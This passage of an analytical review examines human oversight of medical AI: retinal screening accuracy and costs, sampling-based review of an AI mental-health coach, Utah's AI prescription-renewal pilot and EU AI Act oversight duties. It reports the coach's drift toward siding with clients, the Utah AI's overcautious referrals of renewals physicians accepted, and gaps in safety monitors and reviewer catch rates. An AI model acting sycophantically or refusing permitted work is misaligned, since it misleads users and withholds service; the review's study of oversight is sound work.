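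The sensitivity and specificity leave out the 33 patients whose photographs IDx-DR rejected, ten of whom had the disease. With them included, the trial's raw counts give a sensitivity of 88% if the clinic refers them all to a specialist and 83% if it sends them all home. Referring them lowers specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%, because 23 of them didn't have the disease.

Removing the human grader does not necessarily mean missing more disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by a similar standard. But those studies involved different patients, and in their own trial no group of human graders read the same four photographs.

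### The person behind the camera

The US operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, another 12% needed one or two retakes, and the remaining 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. The high share of usable results therefore depended on staff who had time to repeat the photographs.

IDx-DR graded a much smaller share of patients in a German diabetes hospital than in the US study. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covered 875 inpatients photographed in 2020 and 2021. To imitate a busy clinic, the researchers allowed no retakes after the software rejected a set of photographs, and the operators used no pupil-dilating drops. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of patients, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. The remaining 63.4%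 received a grade, almost the same as the share of US patients who succeeded at the first attempt. The patients differed, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that retakes and drops account for much of the gap between the two studies.

Operators also differed in how often they failed to get photographs. One nurse failed with 15.8% of 474 patients and another with 3.3% of 212, while a medical student got photographs of all 86. Equipment may explain some of this difference, because operators failed with 40% of the 47 patients they tried to photograph with one particular camera. IDx-DR rejected between 24% and 31% of the photograph sets that each operator did get. The student's rejection rate fell with practice, from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but was 19% after a break of more than six months. These percentages come from small numbers of patients, but they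 suggest that occasional operators may need refresher training.

When IDx-DR did give a grade, it was often too high. The German version uses four grades, from no retinopathy to severe. Its grade matched an ophthalmologist's examination with widened pupils in 54.2% of patients, was higher in 41.0%, and was lower in 4.8%. For severe disease, its sensitivity was 94.4% and its specificity was 90.5%. Hunfeld and colleagues point out that overgrading is the safer error, but it sends people to specialists unnecessarily.

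Google's retinal software, ARDA, has a longer record in routine use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, which ophthalmologists checked after the software had screened about 600,000 patients. Among photographs good enough to grade, ARDA's sensitivity for severe or more advanced retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded the few cases it missed as moderate, which was still enough for a referral. But the sample included only photographs on which three graders had reached a consensus, which may have excluded some of the hardest ones. Several of the authors worked for Google or its sister company Verily, which helped introduce the software.

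This check is an example of a human on the loop, and it required little reading. Each of 4,537 photographs had three graders, which makes about 13,600 readings, or roughly one for every 44 patients screened. The check can reveal that the software is getting worse, but it can't protect a patient whose photograph isn't in the sample.

### Rejected photographs and extra visits

A patient in Thailand could wait up to ten weeks for a human reading, while Google's AI needed about ten minutes, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. But when Google's researchers followed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for eight months, they saw how hard it can be to take acceptable photographs. The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported in 2020.

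The nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly and in poor light. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how under-resourced clinics struggled to produce photographs of the quality the model required. Patients whose photographs failed had to spend time and money visiting another clinic on another day, which frustrated the nurses. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* notes that slow internet connections also delayed screening and sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments.

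Brant and colleagues explain that Google set ARDA's image-quality threshold high so that the diagnostic model would receive better photographs and make fewer mistakes. ARDA rejected 20.9% of the Indian photographs, while the ophthalmologists considered 13.1% ungradable. It rejected 32.5% of those from patients over 60, who more often have cloudy lenses and small pupils. Because the programme referred patients with a rejected photograph, rejections led to many specialist visits. ARDA rejected 947 photographs in the sample and graded only 674 as showing moderate or worse retinopathy.

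Accepting nearly every photograph is risky too. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested another AI at an Indian community health centre, where it accepted photographs of 99.5% of eyes. Human graders had found 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, and the AI recognised only four of them. Patients with the other 46 could have received a clean result from photographs that the graders couldn't assess. The AI also detected only 78.9% of the cases that needed referral and 26.5% of those with swelling at the centre of the retina. Poor photographs probably don't explain those misses, since the human graders had been able to assess the images.

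Suppose 100 patients have photographs of borderline quality, and 30 of them have disease that needs a specialist. The AI would miss one in five of the diseased patients and falsely flag one in ten of the others. If it grades the photographs, the clinic refers 31 patients and misses six with disease. If it rejects them all as ungradable, the clinic refers all 100 and misses nobody. Rejecting them all therefore adds 69 visits, or 11.5 for each additional case found.

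That assumes everyone goes to the appointment. Suppose half of patients go when the AI has found disease, but only 30% go when they hear that their photograph was unreadable. Then 12 of the 30 patients with disease get treated under the lenient policy and nine under the strict one. It isn't known whether patients behave this way. The review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) found that patients attended referral appointments more often after AI screening, but its studies lacked data on unreadable photographs.

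Sending rejected photographs to a human grader would save some of the visits. If the Indian ophthalmologists' standard is a guide, people could read about a third of the photographs ARDA rejected. In Germany, ophthalmologists could grade fewer than one in five of the sets that IDx-DR rejected, so most of those patients needed a better photograph.

A retake at the same visit, with drops if necessary, is therefore usually the cheaper remedy. Drops take up to half an hour to work and can, rarely, trigger acute glaucoma, which happened to two of 6,760 people in a Dutch study that Hunfeld and colleagues cite. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* (2025) reports that a policy of using drops reduced ungradable photographs in one programme, and that immediate feedback to the operator did the same in a later Thai study. In that study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep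 learning*, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease, but the study excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph.

### Why the mixed arrangement was cheapest in Singapore

Xie and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of grading retinal photographs in *The Lancet Digital Health*, using data on 39,006 patients from Singapore's national screening programme. In the existing arrangement, trained technicians graded every photograph. They had replaced family doctors to save money, as Nguyen, Tan and colleagues describe in *Cost-effectiveness of a National Telemedicine Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program in Singapore*. In the second arrangement, AI graded every photograph and referred patients directly. In the third, AI cleared the photographs it classified as healthy, and people graded only those it flagged.

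Human grading cost $77 per patient over 12 months, AI alone $66 and the mixed arrangement $62, according to Muoio's *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading*. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025), gives the same costs and the accuracy assumed in the model. Sensitivity was 89.9% in all three arrangements, but specificity differed. The table applies these figures to 1,000 patients, assuming 100 have disease that needs referral.

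| | Human grading | AI alone | AI, then human grading of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99.2% | 81.8% | 99.6% |
| Photographs that people grade (sets) | 1,000 | 0 | 254 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 7 | 164 | 4 |
| Cost per patient in the model | $77 | $66 | $62 |

The assumption of 100 in 1,000 seems about right, because grading 254 sets instead of 1,000 reduces the work by 75%, close to the 74% cut in grading costs that Muoio reports for the mixed arrangement. The 254 readings take about two minutes each, so the graders spend roughly eight and a half hours to prevent 160 unnecessary visits to a specialist. In the reviewer's accounting, they correct nearly all of the AI's false alarms at little cost. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* (2023) reports that when Xie and colleagues varied their assumptions, the specificity of the AI working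 without graders affected the cost difference most.

Assuming equal sensitivity favours the mixed arrangement, because it implies that graders never clear a patient whom the AI has correctly flagged. If they cleared one in 20 of these patients, four or five people in every 1,000 would lose a referral they needed. The model also covers only 12 months, so it leaves out the cost of blindness that may result from a missed case years later.

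### When human review stops paying

For any programme that uses AI, having people check its positive results costs one reading for every patient flagged, and saves one referral for every false alarm they remove. If the checks introduce no new misses, they save money when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a reading}}{\text{cost of a referral}} < \frac{\text{false positives that graders clear}}{\text{all patients whom the AI flags}}$$

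Keep the Singapore model's sensitivity and its implied assumption that graders clear about 98% of false positives, and vary only the AI's specificity. For 1,000 patients, 100 of them with disease, the break-even point is:

| AI's specificity | Patients flagged | False positives cleared | Review saves money if a reading costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.8% | 254 | 160 | 63% of a referral |
| 90.7% | 174 | 82 | 47% of a referral |
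| 98.0% | 108 | 18 | 16% of a referral |
| 99.5% | 94 | 4 | 5% of a referral |

If a reading costs $10 and a referral $100, review saves about $700 per 1,000 patients when specificity is 98%, but loses about $500 when it is 99.5%. At 99.5%, graders spend nearly all their time confirming results that were already right. With higher wages for graders or cheaper specialist visits, review would start losing money at a lower specificity, which is why Xie and colleagues warned that their result might not apply outside Singapore.

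A higher rate of disease would also make it harder for human checks of the AI's positives to save money. With an AI of 90.7% specificity, a reading would have to cost less than 47% of a referral if 100 of the 1,000 patients had disease, but less than 19% if 300 did. A hospital clinic where most patients have long-standing diabetes may therefore have less reason to check the AI's positives than a programme that screens everyone with diabetes.

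Delay can matter more than either price. AI alone can give patients a result before they leave, while under the mixed arrangement those with a positive result may have to wait for a person to confirm it. Leigh and colleagues attribute the better attendance after AI screening to this immediate feedback. Suppose 60% of patients attend after an immediate result and 50% after a delayed one. Nine fewer of the 90 diseased patients whom the Singapore AI flags would then see a specialist under the mixed arrangement. A programme could avoid this loss by having graders on call during clinic hours, but each reading would cost more.

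Rejected photographs would also change the calculation. If ARDA's rejection rate applied to these 1,000 patients and the programme referred everyone affected, 209 people would need an examination only because their photographs were rejected, more than the 164 whom the Singapore AI falsely flagged. Few economic models include this cost, according to Leigh and colleagues.

### Modelled savings and observed ones

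Leigh and colleagues reviewed 18 economic studies, of which 13 favoured AI. Nearly all were models that combined accuracy, prices and disease rates from different sources, and about a third had authors with financial ties to AI companies. The results depend heavily on what the modellers assume about people. Lin and colleagues (2023) modelled screening in Shanghai and found that AI was not cost-effective, but they assumed that human graders were perfectly accurate and that the AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%. The AI also saved only 50 cents per screening.

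Where wages are low, replacing the human grader with AI saves little money. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* (2022) puts grading at $1.45 per patient by AI and $3.21 by an ophthalmologist, a saving of about $176 per 100 patients. Ten additional unnecessary specialist referrals among those 100 patients would cancel the saving if each cost about $18. The paper's results favoured AI partly because its model assumed fewer false referrals from the software than from the ophthalmologist.

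The best balance between missed cases and false alarms also depends on local costs. Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,100 combinations of sensitivity and specificity for China. An AI with 96.9% sensitivity and 80.3% specificity was the best value, ahead of a more accurate one that missed more disease (93.3% sensitivity and 87.7% specificity). Over the model's 30 years, preventing blindness justified many extra referrals. A 12-month model like Singapore's is too short to capture that benefit.

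There is little evidence of savings that programmes have actually made. The closest example in the review is a small pilot in Oslo by Karabeg and colleagues (2024). Its listed costs add up to $130 per patient with AI and $273 with an ophthalmologist, including travel and the patient's time. But Karabeg and colleagues priced the AI at a US reimbursement rate of $33 and assumed that both the AI and the ophthalmologist were always right.

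Use in the United States may also be too limited to show savings at scale. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed IDx-DR. Yet Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million US patients where the billing code for AI retinal screening appeared only 3,440 times between 2019 and 2023. A clinic that buys the software but screens few patients still pays for the camera, the training and the operator's time, but saves little grading.

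## Mental-health coaching and prescription renewals: reviewing every output or only some

A grader can check a flagged retinal photograph the next day, but a chatbot must reply within seconds to be much use to someone in distress. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed mental-health clinicians, offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. Clients held 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months, and no clinician approved its replies before they went out. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversees the coach instead.

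The coach helps clients reflect and practise skills from established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Its instructions forbid it from diagnosing, recommending medication, guiding clients through trauma or handling a crisis. When any of these comes up, it should direct clients to their therapist or to emergency resources.

Scult and colleagues reject clinician review of every response because waiting for approval would remove much of the benefit of help outside office hours. They also doubt that it would be safe, because research on vigilance found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. This argument is plausible, but they didn't test it by having clinicians review every reply for comparison.

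### Three layers of oversight

Before release, clinical psychologists write the coach's instructions and test them on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more of his medication than prescribed. A separate language model scores the coach's replies, and the company compares a sample of those scores with clinicians' ratings. Outside security specialists also try to trick the coach into breaking its rules.

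Each client message goes to two language models at once. One writes the reply, while the other checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about the client's safety and offers resources. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether the client may resume. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off.

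Afterwards, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness, and clinicians read some of the conversations. They prioritize those that triggered a safety response, and sample low-scoring and unusually long ones more heavily. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

The clinicians noticed that the software was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that the coach tended to side with clients in conflicts with other people. It carried so much of the earlier conversation forward that its replies gradually came to reflect the client's view, so the company shortened its memory. Someone approving one reply at a time could easily have missed this, because each reply might have seemed merely supportive.

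### What the flags can miss

To check the automatic scores, clinicians read both flagged and unflagged conversations. They found poor quality about four times as often in the flagged ones. The flags therefore help clinicians find problems, but we can't tell from this ratio alone what share of the problems gets flagged.

Suppose the software flags 10% of 350,000 conversations, and that 4% of the flagged ones and 1% of the others are poor. There are then 1,400 poor conversations among the flagged and 3,150 among the unflagged, so the flags miss more than two-thirds of them. If the software flags a share *q* of all conversations, the share of poor ones it catches is

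$$\frac{4q}{1+3q}$$

and it would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half of the poor ones. Scult and colleagues say the flags capture a substantial proportion of quality concerns, but they don't report how many conversations the software flagged, how many the clinicians read, or the two rates behind the ratio. They also don't say whether the clinicians knew which conversations had been flagged, which could have influenced their ratings.

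The evidence on missed harm is even weaker than the evidence on missed poor quality. If a suicidal client wrote nothing that the safety model flagged, her conversation would look ordinary in the company's records. The paper doesn't estimate how often this happened or track which clients later needed emergency care. It reports that 61.9% of conversations ended with more positive or hopeful language and 64.9% with greater motivation. But software rated the conversations, there was no comparison group, and a client can sound hopeful at the end of a chat without getting better.

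All five authors have ties to the product. Three work for Grow Therapy, one advises it, and one is collaborating with it on research. Clients' own therapists could provide a more independent check by recording at the next session whether the coach missed anything serious.

### What it costs to read everything, and what a sample finds

If a clinician needed three minutes to read a conversation, reading 350,000 would take 17,500 hours, or about ten full-time reviewers for a year. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is just over $1 million, or $3 per conversation. Because clinicians would read each conversation after it happened, they could not stop a harmful reply from going out. To do that, they would have to be on duty day and night to approve each message.

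Reviewing every conversation looks much more manageable if clients' own therapists do it. Scult and colleagues report that more than half of the company's clinicians, or at least 12,500, have at least one client who uses the coach. On average, each would have no more than 28 conversations to read over the ten months, which would take less than nine minutes a month. Staying vigilant would also be easier, since nobody would have to read hundreds of conversations in a row. Some therapists would have far more to read than others, and clients might be less candid if they knew their therapist read everything. But reading every conversation after the fact may be more feasible than Scult and colleagues suggest.

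Sampling is much cheaper if the aim is to discover that a type of failure exists. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*:

| Failure rate | Failures in 350,000 conversations | Random conversations to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,500 | 300 | 15 hours |
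| 1 in 1,000 | 350 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35 | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a sample therefore takes less than 1% of the time of full review, but it would probably include only about three of the 350 affected clients. It wouldn't help the other 347 or so, although a correction could protect later clients. For a failure such as encouraging self-harm, even one in 10,000 may be unacceptable, and finding failures that rare by random sampling takes a lot of review time. Flags can reduce that time, but only for failures that the flagging software can recognise.

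### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Physicians check every renewal at first and fewer later. State officials waived legal requirements that would have prevented the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

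A patient verifies her identity and photographs her old prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in her health. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the request to a physician. It can renew about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but not controlled substances or injectables.

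Accounts of the review terms conflict. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. But a state spokesperson told MedPage Today (2026) that physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, the one covering the next 1,000 patients, but the agreement requires review of all of them.

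The difference between 250 in total and 250 per class matters a great deal. If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because

$$(1-0.012)^{250} \approx 0.05$$

An AI that made errors in 1.2% of renewals, or 120 in every 10,000, would still produce a batch of 250 with no errors about one time in 20. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes. If the 250 renewals were spread evenly across nine, each class would have about 28, and finding no errors among the blood thinner renewals would still be compatible with an error rate of about 10%. An error rate that high would be acceptable for vitamin D but not for blood thinners.

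### What the first five months show

The state published results for the first five months in May. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages come to:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 |

In the 65 cases where physicians did not accept a renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. In the 87 cases at the bottom right, they thought the AI had been too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

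A second physician then reviewed the renewals the first had objected to. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises agreement from 91% to 97%, leaving about 22 of the 720 that neither accepted. This test is lenient because reviewing only the objections can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Nobody rechecked the approved renewals for any that the first physician had wrongly accepted.

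The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not know about it. In May the state examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The state has since tightened its health-record requirements and started an independent evaluation, according to slides prepared for its medical licensing board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*).

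The same slides report that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is mildly reassuring, but rare, serious errors wouldn't show up in the agreement rate. If reasonable physicians disagree about 9% of renewals, dangerous renewals at a rate of 1% would hardly change the overall disagreement rate. In a batch of 250, chance alone typically moves the agreement rate by about two percentage points.

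The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months. By then, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and no case in which the AI and physicians disagreed had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". But a physician had to authorize every renewal covered by the update, so the record doesn't show how safe the AI alone would have been.

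### The dispute over reducing review

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) told the state that it had learned of the pilot only after the agreement was in place. It asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it doesn't address whether the later phases would be safe. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

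Doctronic's founders argue that the existing system is the greater danger, because patients go without medication when they can't get a timely renewal. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, they say 125,000 people die each year because they don't take their medication. Renewal delays cause only some of those deaths, and the state acknowledged in its update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. If faster renewals keep patients on their medication, physician review that causes delays can harm patients' health as well as cost money.

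Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval without the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget. Doctronic could make such a change to correct its AI's overcaution. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. The extra approvals would come from cases the AI had previously considered too risky, so physicians' agreement with its earlier approvals would be little evidence that the new ones were sound. It would be sensible to restart full review for newly approved kinds of cases after each such change.

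Seven months after launch, physicians were still reviewing every renewal. By November the state had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Utah had also approved three more pilots in October. In one, Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after the fact, and then reviews at least 10% each month. Even if the physician finds no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could be up to about 3%, which may be tolerable when the usual side effects are redness and peeling. The other two companies need written approval before they reduce human review.

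A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the size of the later samples. If Nolla issued 300 prescriptions a month, a 10% check would cover 30, and physicians would need more than eight years to check the 3,000 required to find a 1-in-1,000 failure. If it issued 30,000 a month, they would check that many in one month. A minimum number of checks would avoid this problem, although a small programme might then have to review nearly every prescription for a long time.

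### How many errors does a reviewer catch?

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer recognises every error she reads. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by giving primary-care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which they could edit before sending. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

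No draft could reach a patient until a physician sent it, but the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Epocrates adds that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that some sent erroneous drafts without edits. These figures imply that only about 20 physicians took part, so the estimate is rough.

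In the earlier accounting, the reviewer corrected about one-third of wrong outputs (the share called *c*). If reviewers of the coaching conversations did no better, they would have to read about 9,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of noticing a 1-in-1,000 failure. Full review would catch about 117 of the 350 failures, at 150 hours of reading for each one caught. At the same catch rate, 250 Utah renewals without a detected error would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 3.6%, instead of 1.2%. Prescription reviewers may well be more careful than physicians clearing an inbox, but the pilot's published agreement rates don't show whether they are.

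The state could find out by putting 100 renewals known to be unsafe into the physicians' queue, blocking them from reaching a pharmacy, and counting how many the physicians reject. That would estimate *c* to within about ten percentage points. Repeating the test would show whether physicians become less attentive over time.

A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary-care message conversations found that AI drafts may not consistently reduce physicians' documentation burden and could add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Thorough editing may take up the time the draft was meant to save, and physicians who do save time may be missing errors.

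### When accepted errors become training data

A reviewer's corrections can also help later patients if the developer uses them to improve the model. The simplest method is to train the model to produce the reviewer's final version of each output. The developer can also train it to prefer the corrected version to the original. Grow Therapy used a slower method, in which clinicians looked for patterns and the company then changed instructions, thresholds or memory. Doctronic's contract describes feedback loops that use clinical outcomes to train the AI.

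All of these methods depend on what reviewers notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers correct 40 of them. The record will contain 60 errors marked as approved. Counting corrections would put the AI's error rate at 4%, when it is 10%, and a model trained on the record would learn from 60 wrong examples as if they were right.

These 60 are also likely to be the most convincing errors, since obvious ones are easier to catch. If training eliminates errors like the 40 that reviewers noticed and leaves the rest, the next 1,000 outputs will contain 60 errors that reviewers tend to accept. Corrections could then fall almost to zero while 6% of outputs are still wrong.

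Wrong overrides also add errors to the record of corrections. If the same reviewers changed 5% of the 900 correct outputs, they would add 45 bad corrections to the 40 good ones, and more than half of the corrections used to train the model would be wrong.

Grow Therapy faces a version of this problem because it uses clinicians' ratings to adjust the software that flags conversations. Scult and colleagues list growing agreement between clinicians and the software as one sign that the feedback is working. But agreement would also grow if the software learned to overlook the same problems as the clinicians.

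To avoid this, a developer needs to check approved outputs as well as corrected ones. In the example, 60 of the 960 outputs that reviewers left unchanged were wrong, so a random sample of 200 of them should contain 12 or 13 errors. Checking all 200 at three minutes each would take ten hours. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision, and should have information the first reviewer lacked, such as the patient's full record or later laboratory results. Otherwise she may well approve the same convincing errors.

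## The EU's legal duty of human oversight, and who answers for a missed AI error

Utah negotiates its terms of review with one company at a time, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers the oversight that developers must make possible, and Article 26 covers what hospitals must do. Neither specifies how many of the AI's errors a person has to catch.

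### What developers and hospitals must do

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

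The developer may build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. So a developer could arguably comply by providing a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and leaving the rest to the hospital.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system endangers patients, they must report the risk and stop using the system.

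Article 26 also requires hospitals to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty may cover how scans are acquired, but it wouldn't prevent what happened in Copenhagen, because a hospital's scans can represent its patients well as a group even if one frame misses a tumour's suspicious features.

Hospitals must keep the AI system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, because an interval cancer can appear up to two years after the mammogram. By then, a hospital that had kept its logs for only six months could no longer check what the AI had shown the radiologist.

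Article 14 requires a second person to check the AI's output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, and not for diagnosis. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

### Which medical AI the duties cover

Most medical AI counts as high-risk because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives diagnostic imaging and decision-support software as examples. It adds that only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves might fall outside the rules.

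The duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rules for older systems.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
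| Stand-alone systems, including some for emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A mammography tool that was already on the market in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt from these duties at a private clinic as long as its design didn't change significantly. This may discourage developers from making significant changes, including ones that would make oversight easier.

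The duties in their present form may never apply to medical devices. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving devices to a part of the AI Act with fewer direct obligations, but the final compromise left them where they were. In a separate reform of device law, the European Commission has proposed applying the Act to devices only to a limited extent.

Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. By 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, it backed removing requirements that appear in both laws, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices, and health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk ones. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with the member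 states.

TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so they have an interest in keeping them.

Device rules also do not cover some of the AI that clinicians use. Toro-Tobon points out that hospitals often develop their own risk scores, and that the generative AI used in primary care is often a general-purpose product. Both are often unregulated.

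### How to test compliance

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". This could mean that overseers must have the right information and controls, or that their oversight must actually reduce harm. The stated aim of oversight, to prevent or minimise risks to health, favours the stricter reading. But the detailed requirements all concern what overseers can do, and neither article requires a comparison of error rates with and without human oversight. A regulator might ask for such evidence under the Act's separate requirements on accuracy and risk management.

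If the oversight duty is read more loosely, complying with it is mostly paperwork. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that is enough.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen offer a better checklist, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. Overseers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. Articles 14 and 26 cover all of these except time, so a hospital would have to interpret the word "support" to include it.

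Overseers could have all four and still miss most errors. The AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial were 90% accurate with normal suggestions and 76% accurate when some were wrong, according to Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*

Testing the stricter reading is feasible. If a tool is right 95% of the time and reviewers correct half of its errors, then by the earlier formula they improve accuracy only if they wrongly override fewer than about 2.6% of its correct outputs. A developer or hospital could test this with 2,000 stored cases whose diagnoses are known, including 100 that the AI got wrong. At two minutes per case, the review would take 67 hours, or just over three hours for each of 20 clinicians.

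That would estimate to within about ten percentage points the share of errors that clinicians correct, and to within one point the share of correct outputs that they make wrong. Differences between clinicians would make both estimates less certain. A test with a higher proportion of errors would be quicker, but clinicians who keep encountering errors may become more alert than they are at work.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

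In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so mammography tools still need the FDA's permission.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, the FDA's guidance on such software emphasizes giving clinicians patient-specific information so that they can review the basis of each recommendation and apply their own judgment. The FDA can reinterpret this condition but can't drop it, because Congress wrote it into law. The EU requires oversight in addition to its other requirements for high-risk AI, while in the US the opportunity for oversight can replace premarket review.

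How much protection this gives depends on what reviewing the basis involves. Ashoo, a physician who writes about medical AI, divides the review of a language model's advice into three tasks. The reviewing physician must check that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. The first task is easy, but the third may require the reviewer to work out the answer independently, which removes much of the reason for using the AI.

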